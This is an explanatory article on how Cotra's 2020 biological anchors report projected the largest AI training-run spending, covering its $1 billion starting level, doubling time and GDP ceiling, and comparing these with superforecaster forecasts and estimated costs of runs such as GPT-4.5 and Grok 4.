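# How the 2020 biological anchors report projected spending on the largest AI training run

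## What the spending schedule does in the model

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) is a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, on when transformative AI (TAI) might arrive. TAI means AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. The forecast depends on how much computation a developer can buy, and so on how much it will spend. Cotra therefore projected the most that anyone would spend on computation for a single training run in each year from 2025 to 2100. This spending schedule starts at $1 billion in 2025, doubles about every two years, and levels off at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy.

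Training turns a neural network, which starts as a set of arbitrary numbers, into a working AI model. The network makes a guess about an example, a program adjusts the numbers to improve the guess, and the cycle repeats an enormous number of times. This arithmetic is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post looking back at the forecast. The cost of a run depends on its total FLOP and on FLOP per dollar, the computation that one dollar buys in a given year.

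### The affordability test

In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Cotra explained how she made "an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution" tractable, since it can't be dated directly. She defined AI as transformative if it makes the world economy double every two and a half years, instead of about every 25 years as it does now. As a proxy for the arrival of such AI, she used a date she could calculate, the year in which some developer can afford the computation to train a transformative model. She meant a single model that would cause this change once many copies of it were at work everywhere.

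Cotra acknowledged that transformative AI might not arrive when a large enough training run becomes affordable. It could come earlier if a collection of smaller, specialised models did the job together, or if programmers wrote part of the system by hand. It could come later because a developer with enough computing power might still lack the data or the training environments.

The calculation for any year Y has four steps.

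1. Estimate how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. The result is a probability distribution.
2. Scale that distribution down for year Y, since researchers keep finding algorithms that need less computation. Cotra assumed that the requirement halves every two to three years or so, up to a limit.
3. Multiply the willingness to spend in year Y by FLOP per dollar in year Y. The product is the computation available to the biggest spender.
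4. Read off how much of the distribution lies below that product. This share is the probability that a transformative model is affordable in year Y.

In symbols, with R for the 2020 requirement, a(Y) for the fraction of it that remains after algorithmic progress, S(Y) for spending and F(Y) for FLOP per dollar:

P(Y) = Pr[ R × a(Y) ≤ S(Y) × F(Y) ]

The distribution for R rests on six "biological anchors", which estimate the training requirement from the computation in a human brain over one childhood, the computation in all animal brains over the course of evolution, the brain's processing speed, or the size of the human genome. According to *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing for AI, the six medians range from about 10²⁸ FLOP for the childhood anchor to about 10⁴¹ for evolution, and Cotra reserved 10% of the probability for the case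 that all six are too low.

Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, a plain-language account of the method, estimates that training a model ten times the size of a human brain on the hardest human tasks would initially cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware lower that price, while the affordable amount rises as the economy grows and AI becomes a larger part of it. The forecast date is when the price falls to the affordable amount.

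The model gives a range of values only for the compute requirement. Cotra told Filan that her estimate of the 2020 requirement covers about 22 orders of magnitude. Spending and FLOP per dollar each have a single value for each year. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, called the model overconfident because it uses single fixed values for core variables, such as the time in which the price of computation halves. His examples did not include spending, but the objection applies to it equally. A reader who doubts the $1 billion can enter another figure and get another curve, but the probabilities don't account for the chance that the schedule is wrong.

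### What the schedule measures

Willingness to spend is the most that any one actor would pay for the computation of one final training run in a given year. The actor may be a company or a government, and the run counts even if nobody publishes its results. The final training run is the one that produces the finished model, so willingness to spend excludes earlier experiments, failed attempts and researchers' salaries. The all-in project cost covers these as well as the final run, and the all-in ratio is that total divided by the cost of the final run. A developer who spends $5 billion on a model whose final run costs $1 billion has an all-in ratio of 5. Budgets for large projects are nearly always all-in figures, so comparing them with the schedule requires dividing by this ratio first.

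All amounts are in 2020 dollars, meaning that Cotra took out later inflation. Four inputs fix the whole schedule, and these are their values in the template spreadsheet that she released with the draft:

| Input | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | $1 billion | Willingness to spend in 2025 |
| Doubling time | 2 years | Time that spending takes to double while it is far below the ceiling |
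| Ceiling | 1% of frontier GDP | Upper limit on spending for one run, as a share of one year's GDP |
| Growth of frontier GDP | 3% a year | Growth after inflation of the largest national economy |

Cotra got the starting level by expecting the steep rise in training costs before 2020 to continue for a few more years. She chose the doubling time by asking what large technology companies could pay by 2040, and the ceiling by looking at the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. To a first approximation, spending in year Y is whichever is smaller:

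$1 billion × 2^((Y − 2025) / 2), or 1% of frontier GDP in year Y

The report's spending curve bends gradually, with a doubling time that lengthens as spending nears the ceiling, until spending grows no faster than the economy. Spending is saturated once the ceiling, rather than the doubling time, determines its level.

### The documents and their versions

The report has no single finished text. Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) dates the work to between about May 2019 and July 2020, and the draft is dated July 2020. She posted it on the forum LessWrong on 18 September 2020 as *Draft report on AI timelines*. In that post, she warned that the quantitative estimates were "very much in flux" and that she had not pinned down many of the inputs. She also asked readers not to share key charts on social media, since the conclusions were not Open Philanthropy's institutional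 view and might contain errors.

The draft has four parts and runs to more than 200 pages with its appendices. Part 1 covers the framework and definitions, and briefly states the 1% ceiling on page 15. Part 2 covers training data, and Part 3 covers the six anchors. In Part 4, Cotra works out when the computation becomes affordable and replies to objections. She argues for the spending inputs more fully in a section headed "Willingness to spend on computation forecast". She put most of her effort into the 2020 requirement and estimated the other quantities much more quickly.

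The numbers are in spreadsheets. Cotra lists a template for readers to complete, "When required computation may be affordable", and three filled-in versions with her best-guess, conservative and aggressive forecasts. The template gives all six anchors equal weight and no chance that all of them are too low. Cotra holds neither view, so the probabilities it produces are not her forecast. But its spending inputs match the round figures in Rohin Shah's summary of the draft for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research.

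*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives Cotra's doubling time for spending as 2.5 years. According to the same post, she arrived at two years for 2025 to 2040 and expected the time to lengthen afterwards, so the two figures probably describe different periods of the same projection. The conservative forecast starts lower, at $300 million. The discrepancy is larger for FLOP per dollar. Cotra's 2020 value for 2025 was 4 × 10¹⁷, and in 2022 she raised it to 3.8 × 10¹⁸, nearly ten times as much. She had based the first figure on an older chip, on rental prices that large companies do not pay, and on the assumption that a training run uses only a third of a chip's theoretical speed.

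### Two years worked through

For the 2025 test, the 2020 values give a budget of $1 billion, which at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 4,000 times the computation used to train GPT-3.

Fifteen years later, in 2040, spending has doubled 7.5 times, which multiplies it by about 181 and brings it to $181 billion. The price of computation halves every 2.5 years in the template, so it has halved six times, and a dollar buys 64 times as much. Available computation is therefore 4 × 10²⁶ × 181 × 64, or about 4.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Spending accounts for 7.5 of the 13.5 doublings in available computation. The result is slightly too high, because plain doubling ignores the ceiling on spending, and growth in the schedule starts to slow before 2040.

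The model compares that figure with an estimate of the compute a training run would require. The "short horizon" anchor assumes that a brain-sized model can learn from feedback on tasks that last between a second and about a quarter of an hour. Epoch AI gives its median as about 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms, more than 20 times what the biggest spender could buy in 2040. If algorithmic progress halves the requirement every three years from 2025 without reaching a limit, the requirement falls to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP by 2040, which the biggest spender could afford.

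On these assumptions, the crossing point is the middle of 2039. With a doubling time of 2.5 years instead of two, it moves to late 2040. If spending stays at $1 billion permanently, so that only hardware and algorithms improve, it moves to about 2049. For this anchor, growth in spending brings the date forward by about ten years, while the disagreement between versions over the doubling time shifts it by little more than one. A starting level ten times too high, which raises the whole schedule tenfold, makes the date about 2.7 years too early, as long as spending is still well below its ceiling.

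A comparison with other people's forecasts also shows how sensitive the model is to spending. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks, whose participants included 80 "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Hadshar replaced Cotra's figures for spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress with the superforecasters' median answers. They expected the largest run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, and their answers implied that spending would double only every 8.4 years. At that pace the largest run of 2040 would cost about $130 million, roughly 1,400 times less than Cotra's $181 billion. Their hardware forecasts for 2040 were much closer to Cotra's, differing by a factor of two or three.

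With the superforecasters' inputs, the probability that a transformative model is affordable by 2050 drops from about 46% to about 20%, and the median date for transformative AI moves from 2050 to around 2090. Hadshar found that the doubling time of spending was the largest single source of the difference. The tournament figures are a poor guide to what developers would pay, since the largest known run had cost more than the forecast $35 million by 2023. They are still useful for testing the model, because using them doesn't change Cotra's distribution for the 2020 requirement.

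## Why the schedule starts at $1 billion in 2025

Cotra estimated that the most expensive training run described in a published paper by 2020 cost about $1 million. Her schedule starts at $1 billion in 2025, a thousand times more. She reached that figure by guessing the size of unpublished runs and applying a growth rate based on the boom of the 2010s. Every later value in the schedule is a multiple of that $1 billion until spending reaches the ceiling.

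### From AlphaStar to $1 billion

The published run trained AlphaStar, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. It took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, a figure that Hadshar quotes from the draft. Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, so the run would cost $1.3 million, or about $1 million. She based that price on renting a V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, for about $1 an hour. So $1 million is roughly what an outside customer would have paid a cloud company for the same computation. DeepMind, whose parent company designs its own chips, probably paid less.

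Cotra guessed that the largest unreleased training run, perhaps for a language model behind Google Assistant or Google Translate, was already two to eight times the size of AlphaStar's and had cost $2–8 million. She accounted for unreleased runs because she was forecasting when a developer finishes a run of a given size, and outsiders may learn of it much later or never.

To rise from $2–8 million in 2020 to $1 billion in 2025, spending has to grow by a factor of 125 to 500. That is about seven to nine doublings in five years, or one every seven to nine months. Cotra's path was steeper at the beginning. According to Hadshar, she expected the largest run to cost $20 million by the end of 2020 and $80 million by the end of 2021, a fourfold rise in one year, which leaves a factor of 12.5 for the next three or four years.

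Cotra started the schedule at $1 billion in 2025 partly because she thought the spending trend would break at about that amount. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) quotes her as expecting that, beyond runs of about that size, "raising money and justifying further spending would become noticeably more difficult", even for very well-resourced laboratories.

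AlphaStar was probably the wrong starting point, because AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that DeepMind announced in 2017, used more computation. Epoch AI reports that Cotra and Tom Davidson estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost $2.8 million. If the largest undisclosed run of 2020 was two to eight times as expensive, it cost between $5.6 million and $22 million, and spending had to double only every eight to eleven months to reach $1 billion by 2025. Starting from AlphaStar therefore makes the projected growth look slightly faster than it was.

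### The trend in "AI and Compute"

The fast growth rate came from *AI and Compute*, an analysis that OpenAI published in 2018. It estimated how many FLOP went into training well-known AI systems from 2012 onwards and found that the largest runs doubled in size every 3.4 months, a factor of about 11.5 a year. Spending rose somewhat more slowly than FLOP because computation was getting cheaper. If FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, as in Cotra's template, a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year, so a developer staying on the 3.4-month trend must spend nearly nine times as much each year.

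Five years of growth at the rate implied by OpenAI's *AI and Compute* would multiply spending by about 50,000. That would take spending from $2–8 million in 2020 to between $100 billion and $400 billion in 2025, and $400 billion is almost twice Cotra's ceiling of 1% of American GDP. Rohin Shah's summary of the draft describes the $1 billion as "in line with" *AI and Compute*, but Cotra can't have extended the measured trend unchanged. Reaching $1 billion in 2025 requires spending to grow by a factor of 2.6 to 3.5 a year, well under half the rate that the OpenAI trend implies. She kept the idea that growth would stay unusually fast but chose the rate herself.

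Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, extrapolated the trend in a 2022 report also called *AI and Compute*. As Epoch AI recounts, they began with a hypothetical run that would have cost over $450 million at Google's cloud prices at the end of 2021. They kept the 3.4-month doubling, assumed that the price of computation halves every four years, and found that by about 2027 a single training run would cost as much as US GDP. Epoch AI objected to the starting point, since almost certainly no known, published system had cost $450 million by 2021. Lohn and Musser answered that they had wanted to show that the growth was unsustainable, and that the conclusion isn't very sensitive to the initial cost. The second point is right, because at roughly tenfold growth a year, a starting cost a hundred times lower delays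 the point when a run costs as much as US GDP by only two years.

The trend could hold for a while because spending started from almost nothing. In Epoch AI's data on 124 notable systems, the fitted cost of a training run rises from two cents in 2009 to $80,000 in 2022. A laboratory can go from spending a few hundred dollars on a run to a few hundred thousand without anyone outside it noticing, but a further thousandfold rise, to hundreds of millions, needs board approval.

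There were also signs by 2020 that the largest runs had already stopped following the trend. Epoch AI estimates that AlphaGo Zero cost $1.5 million to train and remained the most expensive run for about four years, until Microsoft and Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing NLG, a $2.1 million language model, in October 2021. Among large-scale systems published since late 2015, the cost of a run grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Among all 124 systems it grew by a factor of about 3.1 a year, which is in the middle of the range that Cotra's path required.

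So a forecaster had two growth rates to choose from, and the choice depended largely on how they treated AlphaGo Zero. Treating it as typical of the largest runs of its day implies that spending flattened after 2017, while treating it as an outlier, far above what anyone else was paying, implies that the rest of the field was catching up quickly. Epoch AI leaned towards the slowdown and suggested that it had come sooner than Cotra expected, but pointed out that spending on the largest systems can't grow more slowly than the average for long, or the average would overtake it. The runs of the next three years fit Cotra's forecast better.

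### Shah's objection

Shah made his own estimate of AI timelines with Cotra's spreadsheet and lowered the spending inputs when he did. His reason was company budgets. He set the all-in ratio, the whole project's cost divided by that of the final run, at 10. Cotra thought the ratio was between 10 and 100 in 2020 and would fall to between 2 and 10 as runs became expensive, so 10 was a reasonable figure to use. The arithmetic is short:

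- A $1 billion final run at a ratio of 10 means a $10 billion project.
- Google's yearly research and development budget was $26 billion, so the project would take about 40% of one year's budget.
- Over a four-year project it would take about 10% of the research budget.
- If the company booked the cost elsewhere, it would still be about 2% of everything Google spent in those four years.

Even 2% seemed remarkably high to Shah for something that was supposed to happen within five years. He did not rule it out, but he would not have made it his median. The spending forecasts as a whole also felt high to him, closer to upper bounds than to predictions of what people would spend.

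Shah objected that $1 billion was well above the middle of the plausible range. Willingness to spend is by definition a maximum across actors, but that maximum is still uncertain, and a forecaster can guess it too high or too low. The model takes one spending value per year, so an optimistic starting value raises the probability that a transformative model is affordable in every later year until spending reaches its ceiling.

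His numbers depend heavily on the ratio. At a ratio of 5, the project costs $5 billion, or 19% of one year's research budget. At 2, it costs $2 billion, which over four years is less than 2% of the research budget and would be unremarkable for a company of Google's size. Microsoft had also set a partial precedent in 2019 by investing $1 billion in OpenAI, roughly half of it as computing. That money had to cover several years and many models, but it showed, before GPT-3 existed, that a large company would put hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing behind a single developer.

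Cotra did not defend the near-term numbers much. In the LessWrong discussion of the draft, she told one commenter that she hadn't "thought too much about short term spending scaleup". Another commenter expected some companies to fund AI out of altruism or curiosity. She replied that firms were more likely to spend less than the rational amount than to spend more, since they may run short of capital, which is close to Shah's view. Hadshar later made a related criticism of the growth rate after 2025. She read it as assuming that companies can plainly see the reward for building a transformative model, and she took it as an upper bound too.

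### The revisions of 2022 and 2023

In her two-year update of August 2022, Cotra described her forecasts of spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress as simple trendlines that she "didn't put very much thought into". According to Hadshar, she also became somewhat less confident that a $1 billion run would happen by 2025. Her 2020 projection included an $80 million run by the end of 2021, but no run that size had appeared. Epoch AI estimated a 70% chance that the most expensive run of 2021 cost less than $45 million.

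Revenue was also lagging. In a comment three months before ChatGPT came out, Cotra said she had expected language models to be in commercial use by then as personal assistants that write emails and do simple shopping, and as coding assistants that people were more excited about than they seemed to be about Codex, OpenAI's programming model.

Cotra's correction to FLOP per dollar in the same update also implies a lower starting level, though she applied it only to hardware. She attributed the nearly tenfold error to a newer chip (a factor of 2.5), the discounts that big companies get (2.5), and more efficient use (1.5). The newer chip was not yet on sale when DeepMind trained AlphaStar in 2019, but the other two factors apply, and together they cut the run's estimated cost from $1.3 million to about $350,000. The guess for unpublished runs shrinks in proportion, from $2–8 million to $0.5–2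 million. If Cotra had kept her growth factor of 125 to 500 and corrected only the base, the schedule would have started at about $270 million.

That is close to the $300 million in Cotra's conservative forecast, which Hadshar also used in 2023 when she weighed Cotra's forecasts against those of the superforecasters. The main new evidence was GPT-4, which Epoch AI then estimated had cost about $50 million in 2022. That was already more than the superforecasters' $35 million, but spending would have to rise twentyfold in about three years to reach Cotra's $1 billion. Hadshar thought both forecasts would prove wrong, the superforecasters' by much more. She chose $650 million, the midpoint between $300 million and $1 billion, and called the choice somewhat arbitrary.

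She also showed that the early part of Cotra's spending projection was not clearly wrong. GPT-3 cost $4.6 million by one estimate. If unreleased models were two to eight times as expensive as released ones, the largest run of 2020 cost between $9 million and $37 million, a range that includes Cotra's $20 million. Nobody outside the companies could check the multiplier, which made the forecast harder to refute with early evidence.

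### What the largest runs cost

Cost estimates based on the same facts about a training run can differ several-fold depending on whether the computation is priced as rented or the hardware as purchased. The rental method multiplies the hours of chip use by a cloud company's hourly rate, which includes the company's profit. The purchase method multiplies the price of the chips by the share of their working life that the run used.

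Most of the disagreement over GPT-3's training cost comes from how the chips were priced. Lambda Labs, a cloud company, priced the V100 at $1.50 an hour and estimated a total of $4.6 million. Epoch AI spread a purchase price of about $9,000 over two years, which comes to 52 cents an hour. It also assumed that the chips ran at 35% of their theoretical speed, while Lambda assumed 25%. Together, these two differences account for a factor of four and bring Epoch AI's estimate to $1.1 million. The gap is much wider for AlphaGo Zero, with estimates of $1.5 million using the purchase method and $35 million using the public rental price of Google's own chips. Epoch AI suspected that its figure for AlphaGo Zero was too low and that the rental figure was at least two times too high.

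The two methods give the same cost for the largest run of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. At rents of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour, the median estimate is $490 million. Adding the depreciation of purchased chips to the cost of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity also gives $490 million. The number of chip-hours is less certain than the price because it is based largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. American consumer prices rose by about a quarter between 2020 and 2025, so the run cost a little under $400 million in 2020 dollars.

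GPT-4.5 is the most likely candidate for the most expensive training run as of 2024, at about $400 million. OpenAI trained it mostly in that year and released it in February 2025. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI owned no significant amount of computing hardware in 2024, so OpenAI rented the computing power for this run. The table converts this cost, and the costs of some earlier runs, to 2020 dollars.

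| Run | Estimate | What the estimate counts | 2020 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, 2019 | $1 million | Rented computation | $1 million |
| GPT-3, 2020 | $4.6 million | Rented computation | $4.6 million |
| GPT-3, 2020 | $1.1 million | Purchased hardware | $1.1 million |
| GPT-4, 2022 | $40 million | Purchased hardware and energy | $34 million |
| GPT-4.5, 2024 | $400 million | Rented computation | $330 million |
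| Grok 4, 2025 | $490 million | Either method | $395 million |

Cotra's starting level was therefore about 2.5 times too high. Her conservative estimate of $300 million was closer, and Hadshar's $650 million was 1.6 times too high. Epoch AI's adjusted best guess from 2023, $380 million, was almost exactly right, although its unadjusted trendline gave only $60 million. Astral Codex Ten judged in 2026 that Cotra had been "pretty close" on willingness to spend, but that judgment was based on yearly growth rates, not the starting level.

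How much of the projection's error came from the growth rate depends on how cost is measured. Between GPT-3 and Grok 4, the cost of the largest known run rose 86-fold measured by rental prices and about 360-fold measured by purchased hardware. The second figure is well within Cotra's range of 125 to 500. These increases correspond to a doubling every seven to ten months. Her assumption that costs would keep rising at that rate for five more years seemed the weakest part of her projection in 2020 and again in 2022, but it turned out to be nearly correct. At least by the purchase method, more of the error came from the starting cost she multiplied.

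The remaining argument for the $1 billion figure is that a larger run went unpublished. Applying Cotra's earlier multiplier of two to eight for unpublished runs to Grok 4 puts the largest run of 2025 between $800 million and $3.2 billion in 2020 dollars. The multiplier is hard to believe for these years. Epoch AI cites press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training computation in 2024, and a secret run eight times as expensive as GPT-4.5 would have cost more than that. A run twice as expensive would have fit within that budget, taking up over a quarter of it, but a company that had paid $800 million for one model would have had a strong reason to sell access to it rather than keep it secret.

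The $1 billion run was slow to arrive even after 2025. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* found that hardware and energy costs for the leading models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and projected that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027. Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the cost of the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database in 2023 dollars. In July 2026 it was still in the hundreds of millions, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. The true record may be higher, because this maximum excludes models whose cost nobody has estimated.

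Shah's forecast held up better than the reasoning behind it. He doubted a $1 billion run because he could not see a company spending $10 billion on one project. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023. Spending therefore reached that scale soon after the date he was worried about, but it covers everything the company runs, including the service it sells to customers. Only a small part goes to a single final training run.

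The error in the starting level has a limited effect on the forecast of transformative AI. If spending starts 2.5 times lower and everything else stays the same, the "short horizon" anchor's crossing point comes about one year later. The error in hardware prices is larger and has the opposite effect. The draft projected 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the biggest spender of 2025. At the price per FLOP that Cotra adopted in 2022, that much computation costs about $105 million, far less than xAI paid for Grok 4. She did not expect $1 billion to buy a transformative model in any case, and in 2022 she put the chance that training one would cost less than $10 billion at about 15%.

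## Why spending was expected to double every two years

Cotra expected spending on the largest run to double in well under a year until 2025, and after that only about every two years. If spending had kept doubling every eight months from $1 billion in 2025, it would have passed $180 billion in 2030 instead of 2040. She expected the slowdown because very large sums are hard to justify. She got the two-year figure separately, by estimating what a technology company could pay in 2040 and working backwards.

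### Why growth would slow

Cotra thought that the excitement about deep learning in 2020 would lead several companies to do training runs costing a few hundred million dollars. Hadshar quotes a passage from the draft in which Cotra expected promising research results, or very modest commercial benefits, to be enough to justify those sums. Cotra thought that beyond about $1 billion, it would become harder to raise the money and justify spending it.

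A $10 billion run would have taken more than a third of Google's yearly research budget. Few boards would approve that unless they expected a product to earn the money back, and it takes time to build a product and find out whether people will pay for it. Companies would therefore have to wait for revenue before spending more, instead of relying on good results alone as they had before.

That is a reason for growth to slow, but it doesn't determine the new rate. Epoch AI describes Cotra as expecting a return to the long-run historical rate of growth, similar to the rate at which hardware improves. The two rates are close, since the projected spending doubles every two years and FLOP per dollar doubles about every 2.5 years. But in the passages that Hadshar quotes, Cotra starts from company finances and doesn't use the hardware trend in the calculation.

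### What a company could pay by 2040

Cotra asked how much more a company would be willing and able to spend over the next couple of decades if it had already paid about $1 billion for a training run and saw a chance of training a transformative model.

Cotra first considered how much cash the largest technology companies held. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, each had more than $100 billion, and Facebook and Amazon each had more than $50 billion. Apple also had more than $100 billion, and although it had not invested heavily in AI, she thought it could start doing so within five to ten years. Because a handful of executives can decide how to spend a company's cash, she thought any of these firms could put tens of billions of dollars into a sufficiently lucrative project fairly quickly.

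She then added what a large technology company could borrow. Such a company's market value was about ten times its cash, or close to $1 trillion. She doubted that anyone would lend a company much more than it was worth, particularly for a single risky venture, but thought it might borrow 10% to 50% of its market value, which would add $100 billion to $500 billion. She also expected these companies to become a larger part of the economy over 20 years if AI kept improving, which would let them borrow more.

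From this she guessed that a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project to train a transformative model by about 2040. She assumed the whole project would cost between 2 and 10 times as much as the final training run, and put willingness to spend on the run itself at about $100 billion. Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years requires a doubling time of "about two years".

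The $100 billion is an estimate of what a company could pay if it believed a transformative model was within reach. That condition is reasonable for the run that produces the model, because a company that didn't believe in the result wouldn't start. The spending on earlier runs is harder to explain. Backers of a $10 billion run in the early 2030s would have to decide based on what $5 billion runs had achieved, without knowing whether the series would end in a transformative model or a slightly better chatbot. Cotra's calculation joins a starting value and a final value with a smooth curve, and doesn't estimate what would persuade anyone to fund the runs in between.

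The two-year doubling time also depends on the starting level. The most expensive known training run of 2025, xAI's Grok 4, cost about $395 million in 2020 dollars. Spending would have to double every 1.9 years to rise from there to the target of $100 billion in 2040. Doubling every two years from the same start would give about $72 billion. Cotra's reasoning about cash and borrowing supports the $100 billion target, so correcting the start without changing the rate ignores part of her argument.

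*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, an average of $76 billion each, and that forecasts put the 2026 total at roughly double that. At the 2026 rate, the average firm would spend about $300 billion in two years, the size of the project that Cotra imagined for 2040. This is good evidence that companies can finance spending on that scale much sooner than 2040. It is much weaker evidence about spending on a single training run, because capital expenditure pays for buildings and chips that last for years, serve customers and train many models, and some of it has nothing to do with AI.

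Wachter and Wachter also warn that the firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in step with the investment. Cotra similarly worried about how much a company could borrow for one uncertain venture. She may have been right that a limit exists but put it too low, or the firms may have gone past a sensible limit.

### Two years or two and a half

The published doubling times differ slightly. Cotra's "$100 billion by 2040" implies a doubling time of 2.26 years, which she rounded to two, while the best-guess spreadsheet uses 2.5. The table shows the spending schedule for each doubling time, starting from $1 billion and ignoring the ceiling.

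| Doubling time | Growth per year | Spending in 2040 | Year spending reaches $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.41 times | $181 billion | 2038 |
| 2.26 years | 1.36 times | $100 billion | 2040 |
| 2.5 years | 1.32 times | $64 billion | 2041 |

Part of the gap between $181 billion and $100 billion disappears once the curve bends towards its ceiling. If frontier GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020 and grows 3% a year, the ceiling in 2040 is about $380 billion. One simple way to draw a gradual bend is to combine the doubling curve E and the ceiling C like this:

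S = 1 / (1/E + 1/C)

With E at $181 billion and C at $380 billion, the formula gives spending of about $120 billion in 2040. Cotra's spreadsheet may use a different curve, but any curve that flattens gradually has a similar effect, so an initial doubling time of two years is fairly consistent with her figure of about $100 billion. An initial doubling time of 2.5 years is not, because the same formula then gives about $55 billion.

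The spreadsheet labels 2.5 years as the doubling time in 2025, the start of the period, so the figure doesn't appear to be an average for a longer period. Cotra expected the doubling time to lengthen as spending neared the ceiling, but that doesn't explain the figure, because a curve that slows down can't begin with a longer doubling time than its average for the next 15 years. Hadshar noted that the number was a point estimate for 2025. When Cotra reviewed Hadshar's post, she confirmed that it made sense to treat 2.5 years as the doubling time from 2025 onwards.

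The passages that Hadshar quotes don't explain why the doubling time changed from 2 years to 2.5, but Cotra's ranges allow both. If "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion to $500 billion for the whole project, and that is 2 to 10 times the cost of the final run, then the final run costs $20 billion to $250 billion. The doubling time is then 1.9 to 3.5 years. The geometric mean of the range for the run is about $70 billion, which gives 2.4 years. That is closer to the spreadsheet's 2.5 than to the draft's 2, but it may be a coincidence.

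Cotra argued for a two-year doubling time in the July 2020 draft. The same figure is in the template, and Epoch AI treated it as her best guess. Reproducing her forecast calls for the 2.5-year figure, because Hadshar lists it among the best-guess inputs that give a 46% probability of an affordable transformative model by 2050. Cotra may have entered 2.5 years in 2020 and rounded it differently in the text, or changed the spreadsheet cell later. She published no final version of the draft, so it is unclear which figure she settled on.

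### The superforecasters' answer

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, people who had the chance to read Cotra's arguments gave a much lower forecast. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects connected with existential risk. The organisers put them in teams, where they argued in writing and then submitted a summary of their reasons.

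Question 46 was how much developers would spend on computation for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Each participant gave five estimates for each date, ranging from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Thirty-one or 32 superforecasters answered each question that Hadshar used. Their median forecast for 2024 spending was $35 million.

Nobody in the tournament forecast a doubling time. Hadshar inferred it from the medians for 2024 and 2050, which are 26 years apart:

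doubling time = 26 × ln 2 / ln(2050 forecast ÷ 2024 forecast)

The result was 8.4 years. She repeated the calculation with the group's medians for the low and high values to get a range. Working back from her doubling times gives approximate forecasts for 2050.

| Forecast | Largest run by end of 2024 | Doubling time | Largest run by 2050, worked back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most conservative | $10 million | 11.2 years | $50 million |
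| Median | $35 million | 8.4 years | $300 million |
| Most aggressive | $70 million | 6.7 years | $1 billion |

Even at the aggressive end, the largest run of 2050 costs what Cotra expected the largest run of 2025 to cost. The range describes uncertainty about the group's median. It understates the uncertainty about growth because each row pairs similar percentiles for the two dates. A forecaster might well expect low spending in 2024 and high spending in 2050, but no row combines the two.

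The method also ignores the forecast for 2030. One team expected the cost of the largest run to level off or even fall after 2030, as cheaper computation and better algorithms offset the growing size of models. That view implies fast growth for a few years and then almost none, but a single doubling time spreads the growth evenly over 26 years. Cotra's model therefore projects too little spending in the 2030s for someone with this view, even if the 2050 value is right.

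Forecasters who disagreed with Cotra did so mostly because they used a different method. Forecasters with low answers multiplied the cost of current runs by a modest factor, while those with high answers looked at company budgets or past megaprojects, as Cotra had. Several teams thought costs had stayed around $10 million for years. They pointed out that GPT-3 cost only $4.6 million by one estimate, while the trend OpenAI published in 2018 implied hundreds of millions of dollars by 2021. Others thought that Meta and Google were cutting costs, that developers were running out of text to train on, or that future systems would consist of many small models trained separately. One forecaster suspected that recent runs had been partly for show and that companies would soon stop paying for them.

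Some teams expected competition between rich companies and revenue from AI products to push spending up. A few allowed for a national or international project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, or for explosive economic growth driven by AI that would make any spending limit meaningless.

The low forecasts were wrong almost immediately. GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained but not yet announced when the tournament closed, probably cost more than the median forecast for 2024. Cotra had considered unreleased models, and the tournament's rules counted them, but Hadshar found no sign in the teams' arguments that anyone had taken them into account. By the end of 2024 OpenAI had spent about $400 million on GPT-4.5, which was more than 11 times the median forecast for that date, nearly six times the aggressive one, and more than the median forecast for 2050.

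The 8.4-year doubling time therefore no longer works as a forecast. Spending would have to fall between 2024 and 2050 to get from the actual 2024 figure to the superforecasters' 2050 median. The experts' forecasts for Cotra's inputs were closer to hers than the superforecasters' were, by around a factor of ten, although only 14 to 21 experts answered these questions and only five or six of those specialised in AI.

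### Growth rates since 2020

Some writers give growth in spending as a yearly multiple and others as a doubling time. For a doubling time of T years and a yearly multiple of m:

m = 2^(1/T), and T = ln 2 / ln m

A doubling time of two years is growth of 1.41 times a year. A multiple of 1.7 is a doubling time of 1.3 years.

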